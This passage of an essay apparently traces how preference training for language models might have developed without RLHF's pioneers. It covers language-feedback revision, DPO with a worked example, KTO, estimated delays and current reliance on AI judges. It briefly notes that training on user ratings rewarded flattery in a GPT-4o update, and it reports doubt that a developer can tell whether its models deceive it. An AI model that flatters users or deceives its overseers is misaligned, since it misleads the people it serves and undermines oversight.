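Instead of reinforcement learning, companies could also have kept supervised training and used a scorer to choose the examples. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback (2022)* describes one such method. A person writes a comment on a model's answer, the model produces several revisions, a scoring function picks the one that best follows the comment, and the model then trains on the chosen revisions. The method requires a model that can follow the comment. On the task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5 percent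 of the time and the smallest only 1 percent. Researchers in 2018 could not have used the method, because they had no model large enough.

Companies with many users could have trained models on thumbs-up ratings or the length of conversations. These signals are easy to collect, but training on them can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened raters partly for their ability to spot harmful text, and asked them to mark invented facts. A company would have had its own reasons to do some of this, such as keeping its assistant from embarrassing customers. But without the safety researchers, user satisfaction might have carried more weight than truthfulness.

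A later method suggests that preference training could even have skipped the reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several such methods, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO starts from the fact that, under a KL penalty, the best policy π multiplies each probability in the original model π₀ by exp(r / β) and rescales the results. Solving this for the reward gives

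r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x. It therefore cancels when two answers compete, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B)) ]))

Suppose β = 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The two logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the bracket is 1.39, and the formula gives A a 67 percent chance of winning. If a rater chose A, ordinary training on the pairwise loss then moves the model further towards A and away from B. Training doesn't use a separate scorer or require the model to generate new answers.

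Rafailov's group derived DPO from the goal of RLHF, so it might not have come first. But DPO uses the same loss Microsoft used for RankNet and needs only a language model and a set of comparisons, so an engineer who knew search ranking could plausibly have arrived at something similar. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. That would have suited a company whose data consisted of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

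### How long the delay might have been

Without Christiano and a few close colleagues, the first convincing demonstration of RLHF on a general language model would probably have come in 2020 or 2021 rather than 2019. By Christiano's account, Schulman turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would have done so even without RLHF. The groups in Heidelberg and Darmstadt were also still publishing on human feedback. A product like ChatGPT would probably have been delayed by less than a year, because supervised training could have partly replaced RLHF.

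Without OpenAI and DeepMind, a delay of two to five years seems more reasonable. Much of it would come from waiting for somebody to build a general text generator and offer it to the public. Google had LaMDA and its scorer by January 2022, but was in no hurry to release the model. Once millions of people used such a chatbot, generating several replies and choosing one would have become expensive enough to push engineers towards RLHF.

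It is hard to argue for a much longer delay, because reinforcement learning could have reached language models another way. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. Researchers had been training text generators on automatic scores since 2015, so they did not need RLHF to think of this. Once a company had built the software to train a large model this way, replacing the checker with a model of human preferences would have taken little extra work. This route could still have taken until the mid-2020s, and RLHF may have sped up work on checkable answers too, by giving labs experience in training language models with reinforcement learning.

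These ranges are judgments based on the dates and the groups involved, and nobody can test them. They would be too short if other companies had kept treating language models as research projects, as Google largely did until ChatGPT was released.

### Human judgments in 2026

Human preferences are now only part of the feedback that language models learn from. For mathematics and much of programming, a program can check the result more cheaply and reliably than a rater can. AI models also do some of the work that raters used to do. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training for harmlessness. Ngo observes that Anthropic has since handed more and more of its evaluation to AI, and doubts that the company can reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

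Human judgment matters most where no program can check the answer, as with the two poems about a goldfish. Even DeepSeek, which trained R1 mainly on checkable problems, used models of human preferences for general requests. Ngo thinks grading work that nobody can yet verify may be the next major obstacle to more capable AI. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how much of this grading people still do. AI judges also depend indirectly on human judgment, because they learned from human writing and often from human ratings.

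While developing RLHF, Christiano and his colleagues discussed the possibility that a sufficiently good model might predict people's preferences without new data from raters. If preference training had reached language models only in 2025, its developers could have asked an existing model which answer was better, and might never have hired a large team of people to compare answers.
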